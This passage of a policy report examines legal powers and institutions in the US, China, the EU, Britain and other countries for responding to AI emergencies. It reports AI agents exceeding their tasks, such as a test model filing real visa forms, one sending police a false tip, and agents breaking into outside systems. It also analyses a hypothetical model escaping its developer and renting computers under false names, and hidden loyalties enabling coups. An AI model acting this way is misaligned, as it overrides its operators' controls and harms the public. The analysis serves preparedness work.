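On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate all these agencies. The executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general since 29 September, so the name does not imply that any system surpasses humans. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national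 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The charter gives the Force no new legal powers. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the Force will review AI risks and how the government learns about hacks and breaches. The Force will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Until then, it can act only through powers that its members and their colleagues already hold. None of its four leaders runs the Commerce Department, Homeland Security or the FBI, the bodies most likely to restrict a model, help its victims or seize the computers it runs on.

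The Force had its first incident within a week. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the company did not detect until late September.

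The Force responded on 9 October with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it.

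At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents. The next day, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

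By November the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. Officials at a meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, so that AI developers would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this account to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a similar discussion about banks, energy suppliers and other critical services. It adds that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, so this protection could lapse while the Force was still designing more.

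The Force has so far made more progress on reporting than on response, and it has not yet announced who would order a response if a report warranted one.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The best evidence of how fast the government can act on a model predates the Force. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited "national security authorities" but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

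The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them completed it, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

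The order's legal basis remains unconfirmed because the government has not published the letter. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Under that act, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known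 use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The act partly explains the order's reach, because it defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which could cover Anthropic's foreign engineers. That definition is harder to apply to ordinary customers, who receive a model's answers but never its code. A worry about software flaws also does not fit easily within a power over weapons of mass destruction, if that was the power Commerce used. Anthropic complied and the controls ended quickly, so the episode settled neither question. A company that went to court would start at a disadvantage, because the act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. It would probably have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the act.

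Commerce acted three days after the release, and its order took effect immediately. But the full shutdown was partly accidental. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. With such a check, it could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew the Amazon technique. The order also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models. A developer with only US citizens on its staff could have complied fully while its model continued doing AI research inside the company, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

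### Other laws a president could use

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most obvious way to take over computing power. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of their other work. He could order a cloud company to serve government testers or vaccine researchers before its other customers. An order could go out in a day, though moving the work on to new machines would take longer. The act protects companies from damages if complying makes them break other contracts.

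How far the Defense Production Act reaches into cloud computing is untested. The President can use it to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The act is better suited to getting something made or delivered than to stopping something. Officials could try to shut down a model by claiming all the computers it runs on, but a judge might treat that as a disguised ban. Most of the act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

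The same law gives the government a way to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the courts never settled whether a law about industrial production could support a permanent reporting duty for AI. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, though a bill in Congress would make NSA reviews compulsory. The FTC can already compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually gives them weeks to reply.

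The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 works well against foreign threats. Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He can do all of this in one day. If a Chinese company rented American computers to run a stolen model, the act would let him cut it off. But it would be hard to identify either a foreign threat or a foreign interest if an American company lost control of its own model on American computers. The act also exempts "information or informational materials", which is partly why federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020. Courts have not yet decided whether that exemption covers a model's answers or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

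Criminal law may be quicker and safer than any of these. A judge can approve a search warrant by telephone. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, entered hundreds of privately owned email servers and deleted access tools that hackers had left there. That precedent could help against a model that had broken into other people's computers, but not against one that its developer was running lawfully, even if its test results were alarming, because there would be no crime to investigate.

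All these laws have the same gap. No existing power clearly lets an official order a dangerous model switched off if it is still inside an American company, only American employees use it and nobody has broken the law. The President could still ask the chief executive to switch it off, and the company might well agree. OpenAI paused training runs in August and September without an order, and Anthropic obeyed the June letter while disputing the reasons for it. But a company would be least likely to agree when it thought that stopping would let a competitor win.

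### An escaped model on rented computers

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's network and rents computers from several cloud companies under false names. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, describes a similar danger. In its scenario, a model speeds up its developer's research tenfold, and the company's safety staff fear that it will soon be able to break out and copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees want to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

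The developer would probably have the best chance of noticing the escape, through a large data transfer or a gap in its logs. A cloud company might see only a new customer with an unusual payment card and a heavy workload, as it would with many legitimate start-ups. Federal agencies do not routinely monitor what private customers run on rented machines, so they would most likely hear from the developer, a cloud company or a victim. If the developer missed the escape, they might hear first from the victim, as happened with Hugging Face.

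The caller would have more choices than in 2024, because the October practices set up channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The three agencies also defined a "control incident", which Hoefer explains is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls, whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. In an ordinary cyber incident, the computers are the target of the attack. In the first few hours, officials probably could not tell whether a thief had stolen the model and rented the machines, or the model had left by itself, which would be a control incident. They would have to respond before they knew which it was.

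It is also unclear who would lead. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attackers and Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. That division works when there is a human attacker to pursue. In this case, CAISI would know most about testing the model, the developer would know most about its behaviour, the NSA might be best at tracing it, and the FBI would have the closest thing to a power of seizure. The Force could bring them together, but its published tasks are to coordinate and recommend, and nobody has said publicly that Clayton could overrule a cabinet secretary. A dispute would therefore go to the White House, which could settle it quickly if someone there understood the question.

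The quickest shutdown would need no government order. A cloud company can close an account within minutes if the customer has broken its terms, and giving a false name would normally count as a breach. Finding every account would be harder. If the model had copies at five companies, and each company had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and stopping its copy within a day, the chance of stopping all five in that time would be only 59 per cent. At 99 per cent per company, it would be 95 per cent. One surviving copy might be enough for the model to start again. A list of round-the-clock contacts at every large cloud company, with an agreed way to prove that a request was genuine, might therefore help more than another emergency power.

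Legal orders would matter if a company hesitated, perhaps because it was unsure that the customer was an AI model or worried that switching off a shared machine would also cut off a hospital. The FBI could then ask a judge for a warrant to seize or enter the machine, because the model's break-in or false payment details would give grounds to suspect a crime. An export control letter would be nearly useless, since the escaped model has no supplier who can withdraw it. If some of the computers were abroad, the US government would need help from the local police. Without it, the government could consider a military cyber operation, which the host country might mistake for an attack.

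Investigators would also want the evidence. The October practices call for companies to preserve it and reconstruct what their agents did, but switching off a rented machine may erase its memory. Where possible, the cloud company should first cut the machine's network connections, then copy its memory, and only then shut it down. Staff would need to know this in advance, because their natural reaction in an emergency would be to switch the machine off immediately.

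### What the audits found, and what has changed

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations in 2024, most of them borrowed from fields such as nuclear safety, counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. They noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report omitted AI, and that agencies had no clear division of responsibility for an emergency that crossed their boundaries. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, supported the Trump administration's wish to avoid heavy regulation. It argued that preparation would help, because a badly handled disaster could set back American AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

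| Need | What the audits recommended | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere to report | A hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies (Wasil and colleagues) | Voluntary channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, with a reporting process still in design |
| A body in charge | A dedicated emergency unit (Wasil and colleagues); CAISI as lead agency for AI risks (CNAS) | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates, under the Director of National Intelligence |
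| Eyes inside companies | Auditors or resident inspectors with privileged access (Wasil and colleagues) | Developers' own promises to admit outside auditors |
| Compulsory information | A plan for mandatory testing and reporting in case voluntary measures fail (CNAS) | Reporting "not optional", but with no stated penalty |
| Plans for specific emergencies | Plans with agreed triggers (Wasil and colleagues); contingency plans that speed up decisions (CNAS) | Recommendations from the Force due around February 2027 |

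Most of the changes came after the summer's incidents, and several came within two weeks of the Force's creation. It is encouraging that the executive branch can move this fast when it wants to, but most of the new measures are voluntary. In the White House accord of 29 September, companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord has no legal force. An inspector under Wasil and colleagues' scheme would work for the government, whereas an auditor under the accord depends on the company for access and possibly for payment.

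The choice of lead also differs from what CNAS wanted. CAISI has the technical staff and a working relationship with developers, while the Director of National Intelligence has direct access to the President and to classified information. In a fast-moving emergency the Director's access might matter more, since technical advice is of little use if it takes nine days to reach a decision-maker, as it did in Australia. But an intelligence chief is used to secrecy, and the lead would need to tell cloud companies, hospitals and state officials a great deal.

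### The danger of emergency powers

The obvious remedy for the gap in the law is a statute that lets the government shut down a dangerous model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, warned in November 2026 that a president could use such a power against companies he disliked, or against models whose output he disliked. This worry is hard to dismiss after the June order, for which the government gave few public reasons. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but it is difficult to disprove because the government's letter is unpublished.

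Cato accepts that a narrow statute might be justified, but would attach four conditions. A single named agency would have to bring the case, the law would set a clear threshold, the government would carry the burden of proof, and a judge would have to approve the shutdown, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. Cato cites an example of such a threshold from a draft law by Anthropic, which defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if it comes with a transparent process based on technical facts.

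These conditions would have improved the June order, which had no published standard and no judge. They would be harder to meet with an escaped model. In the first hours it would not have killed anyone, so the government would have to prove what it might do, using logs that the developer holds. Getting a judge's approval first could also take time that officials don't have. American surveillance law has a compromise that could be used here. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise wiretapping for foreign intelligence at once, but has to apply to a court within seven days. A shutdown order could work in the same way and expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. One official could still act alone, which Cato would object to, but three days without a model is a limited harm, and the official would know that a judge would soon read the evidence.

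Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a graver danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and police, many of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few leaders would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties trained into a model, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. A head of state or the head of an AI company could use any of these.

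On this argument, the power to take over a model is far more dangerous than the power to stop one. A president gains little directly from switching off a system, although he could favour one company by stopping its rivals. But if he used the Defense Production Act to claim a large share of the country's computing power and secretly ran the most capable model on it, he might gain the means to ignore Congress and the courts. A government-run AGI project would carry the same risk.

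Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive access to the strongest models. Emergency legislation could apply the last recommendation by requiring that, whenever the executive takes control of a model, congressional overseers and the courts get access to one of similar ability. This would increase the risk of leaks and could be awkward during a crisis, but those responsible for judging whether the emergency was over would not have to rely on the word of people who benefited from prolonging it.

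## Who would act in China, Europe, Britain and other countries?

An American president can send officials to the developer's office. Most other governments would face an emergency caused by a model that a foreign company had trained abroad and that they might never have tested. China is the main exception because it has its own frontier developers. The European Union (EU) has a detailed law for frontier developers and Britain has one of the best teams for testing their models, but neither could switch off a model running in California.

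### China

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these aims with the rules that Chinese developers had to follow in early 2026.

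Officials would start from a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems", which China built in the early 2000s. The plan is a set of written emergency plans for every level of government. The three systems are the institutions in charge, the procedures that connect them, and the laws that give them their powers. One of those laws, the Emergency Response Law, divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness: officials and companies reduce risks and settle in advance who will do what.
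2. Monitoring and early warning: they look for signs of trouble.
3. Response and rescue: they contain the harm.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: they repair the damage and revise their plans.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has applied the same phases to AI. Its emergency guidelines, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They also recommend that companies use automated tools to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. For an escaped model, Zhang and colleagues propose also monitoring data centres for signs that the model is copying itself, then cutting off its access to computing power. However, the TC260 guidelines are not binding, and neither is much of Chinese policy on dangerous AI.

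| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before a public launch |
| Cybersecurity Law (revised October 2025) | Binding | New provisions on monitoring, assessing and overseeing AI risks |
| Basic security requirements (April 2025) | Recommended standard, but it supplies the criteria for the binding assessment | 31 risks, mostly about content, fairness and reliability |
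| Emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | Guidance | Incident types, severity levels and the four phases |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, among other risks |
| Industry safety commitments (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | Testing before release and throughout a model's life |

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before launching it. The US federal government has no equivalent requirement. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that new rules would handicap American companies because China places no comparable restrictions on its own, but this is wrong for services open to the public.

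Chinese developers face stricter checks than Californian ones before launching a chatbot, but looser legal duties on catastrophic risks. China's pre-launch assessment mostly checks whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and works reliably. A February 2024 draft of the security standard mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological and chemical weapons, but the standard adopted in 2025 does not require tests for these dangers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

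China also requires registration only when a company offers a service to the public, so a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face would not have needed it. For models used internally, the government relies largely on voluntary commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the signatories keep them. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek, one of the best-known, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skill but has not released the findings.

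Chinese officials would probably do more in a crisis than written rules suggest. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. By March, central regulators had moved to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, without waiting for an AI law or a disaster. But the episode did not test whether the state would stop a private company's most valuable training run, which is harder than restricting software in offices it owns.

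The Chinese state does have stronger tools at home. During a major security emergency, the Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to approve temporary limits on network communications in a region, which could isolate a data centre. A Chinese company would also find it hard to refuse an informal request from its regulator. These tools would do little about a model that had already spread. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, and nobody can recall downloaded copies, so suspending access would stop only the developer's own service. China also has no legal authority over models on computers in other countries, whoever made them.

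Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make registration conditional on a frontier safety policy, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and states what it will do if a model reaches them. This would fill the largest gap in the first two phases and could use China's existing registration system. They acknowledge that the proposal is weaker on the last two phases. It also relies on companies to test themselves honestly. The State Council has said more than once that it is drafting AI legislation, but the national legislature had not passed any when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

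### The European Union

On paper, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No American agency clearly has this power. The Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU's AI Act against the providers of such models since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Poor safeguards can cost a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

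The AI Office used these powers for the first time on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In the first, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

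On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The companies had reported the largest incidents promptly, however. Commission officials said that both had told them about the summer's break-ins before the public knew (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)).

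Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal investigations of the two companies might open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the answers to its requests. Four months after gaining its powers, it was still collecting information about attacks from July or earlier. That is a normal pace for a regulator building a case that will survive in court. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, took three days, and it is not yet known whether the Commission could order an urgent recall as quickly.

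#### Which incidents companies have to report

The AI Act contains two reporting duties, and a postponement in July 2026 affected only one. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers have to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to Zhang and colleagues, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that have not signed the code have to show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. This duty is in force, and the AI Office can now punish breaches.

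The reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for testing what governments could do in many different AI crises, states that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. That may be formally correct, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the rules that define a high-risk system apply, the duty covers few systems or none. For now, a frontier developer therefore has to tell the EU if its agent breaks into a hospital, but the maker of a faulty recruitment tool probably does not have to report the fault.

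Even the duty under Article 55 covers only serious incidents, so near misses can go unreported. The act also exempts some research done before a model goes on sale. Bloomberg's sources thought the summer's break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If they are wrong, the AI Office's power over a model is weakest during that research, when the developer may know least about it.

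#### Few staff and no security mandate

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe was not ready for a fast transition to AGI. They praised the AI Office's legal mandate and the researchers it had hired. But its starting budget of €46 million was less than half the initial funding of UK AISI, which serves a much smaller population and is not a regulator. The office also hired slowly, and its pay scales put off technical experts. Its team was too small to keep the EU's other institutions informed about frontier AI, let alone 27 governments.

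The Commission also had trouble getting access to models. By May 2026, UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August the AI Office has been able to insist on an evaluation, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments. It will still need specialists to run the tests and interpret the results.

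More money would not fix the division of authority between the EU and its member states. Member states are responsible for defence and national security, so the AI Office has no mandate in either area. If an escaped model rented computers in Frankfurt, the office could question the developer, but German police and cybersecurity officials would have to deal with the machines. In late 2025 Germany had AI units spread across its chancellery, ministries and agencies, but no dedicated body for tracking frontier AI. France had INESIA, a group of existing institutes supervised jointly by its national security secretariat and economics ministry. Critics doubted that INESIA's budget was stable enough and worried about rivalry among its members.

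A recall would have limited effect outside Europe. A recalled model could keep running in the United States, and Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Taking the model off the European market would protect users there and deprive its developer of revenue, but European companies and hospitals that relied on it would lose it at once. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a recall might also start a trade dispute during an emergency.

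### Britain

Britain organises its preparations around a classified list of possible emergencies, the National Security Risk Assessment, which has a public version called the National Risk Register. Each risk on the list has a lead department, which estimates its likelihood and impact, describes a reasonable worst case and leads the planning. A risk that is not on the list may have no department responsible for it. When several departments have to act, the COBR Directorate, which the government formed in 2025, coordinates the response.

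Britain's risk register can omit a sudden AI crisis because it seems too distant or too unlikely. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the period as "two to five years". The two figures are compatible, because the 2023 edition of the register used two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and five for accidents and natural hazards. An AI system that escapes by itself has no human attacker, so officials might first have to decide which period applies.

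A two-year limit would exclude a crisis that officials in 2026 expected in 2029. Once the crisis was near enough to include, the government would have at most two years to find staff, write plans and pass any legislation. The likelihood floor causes a different problem, because someone has to estimate the probability. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a national AI disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100 million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, well above the floor. The geometric average, a common choice when estimates differ so widely, is about 1 in 316,000, which is below it. The choice of average could therefore decide whether the risk goes on the list. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above the floor, but officials would still have to accept those forecasts.

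The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, while its National Security Risk Assessment covers acute risks (UK Government, 2025). This division is sensible because AI makes many other emergencies more likely or more severe, and departments already exist to handle those emergencies. The 2026 register added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water supplies, police communications and national data infrastructure, partly because AI tools had become better and easier to obtain (IBTimes UK, *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*). Officials responsible for water can plan for an attack on a waterworks in much the same way whether a person or an AI model carries it out.

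The arrangement works less well when officials have to stop the model itself. A department could restore the water supply without learning where the model was running or which cloud company to call. Departments might also treat five simultaneous attacks as separate emergencies before anyone realised they had the same source.

Two newer exercises partly make up for this. The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined 23 things the government might need to do in a crisis, whatever its cause, and for the first time a red team looked for weaknesses in the findings. Because the assessment starts from what the government would need to do, it does not need an agreed probability for each disaster. Mengesha and colleagues call it Britain's only active route for preparing for an acute AI crisis, but point out that it lacks a set of AI scenarios and that no named body is responsible for working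 out which AI capabilities departments collectively need.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, which range from slower progress than people expect to a rapid take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials can use them to test whether a policy on schools or energy would still make sense if AI advanced much faster. The scenarios include the fast case that the risk assessment tends to leave out, but they do not assign anyone a task. The document is also explicitly not government policy.

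#### Stopping a model on British soil

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a power to shut down a malfunctioning model, arguing that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power" to order this. The government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported. This objection holds for a model in an American data centre but is weak for one running on computers in Slough, where a British order could make a difference.

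The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the British government to make temporary emergency regulations, including orders to seize or destroy property, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government could probably use the act to disconnect a British data centre once an escaped model had begun to cause serious harm, or was clearly about to. That would be harder to justify if the model was idle. No government has used these powers, and the act is now under review.

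By early December the government was strengthening the institutions and rules around such a decision. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend British cybersecurity rules to data centres and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had asked UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry to work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The December announcements asked developers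 to be open about their models but did not add the regulatory power that she had said was missing.

Britain's strongest asset is UK AISI's access to American models, which the American government can take away. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing such models. In October Narayan said that UK AISI had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British officials can at least meet some frontier researchers without leaving the country. But its parent company is American and might receive conflicting orders from the British and American governments.

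### Countries without frontier developers

The Netherlands and Australia have no companies training frontier models, but each controls something that could matter in a crisis. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export these machines, which gives it some influence over how much computing power another state can build. It has never allowed one to go to China.

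Export licences work slowly, though. Refusing to license a machine reduces the supply of chips that a factory would have made a year or more later, and does nothing about chips already in a data centre. The Netherlands could use this power to slow a long race, but not to stop a dangerous model within days. The Dutch government is also not entirely free to use it. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington its own means of restricting sales, and the buyer may retaliate against a refusal.

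In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The law let ministers act quickly against a company on their own territory, but they could not prevent a larger country from retaliating. Negele and colleagues similarly conclude that Europe's main strategic levers give it only limited influence.

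Australia has no comparable hold on the chip industry, but it has more direct emergency powers over computers at home. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers some data storage and processing companies, including those that serve the government. During a serious cyber incident, the Home Affairs Minister can order such a company to provide information or take a specific action. If the company cannot or will not deal with the attack, the minister may authorise the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, to intervene. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must agree first.

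That could help against an escaped model on rented machines in Sydney, and it is clearer than Britain's general emergency law. But the conditions are strict. The incident has to affect critical infrastructure and put something like national security or economic stability at serious risk. A model that was paying for its computers and attacking nobody in Australia might not meet them, even if officials elsewhere urgently wanted to find it.

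Both countries can also reduce the damage without controlling the model. They can fix weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, keep manual ways of running essential services, and rehearse cutting off infected networks. They don't need a foreign developer's permission for any of this, and it would also help against human attackers. Britain's experience suggests that quick improvements are possible. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

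Even with good defences, the Netherlands and Australia would have to rely mostly on others for early warning. The Netherlands can draw on the AI Office and NATO allies. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but it still learned late that an OpenAI agent had been inside its Medicare portal. Burnham has offered other countries UK AISI's help in testing frontier models. For a government with few specialists, that may be the cheapest way to get a competent opinion, provided that the United States continues to give the British testers access.

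## What do crisis exercises and past emergencies show?

A government can look for gaps in its plans by rehearsing for possible emergencies or studying past ones. Rehearsals are usually tabletop exercises, in which participants hear news of an invented crisis and decide how to respond. RAND has run a long series of these on advanced AI, and a few governments have begun to hold their own.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

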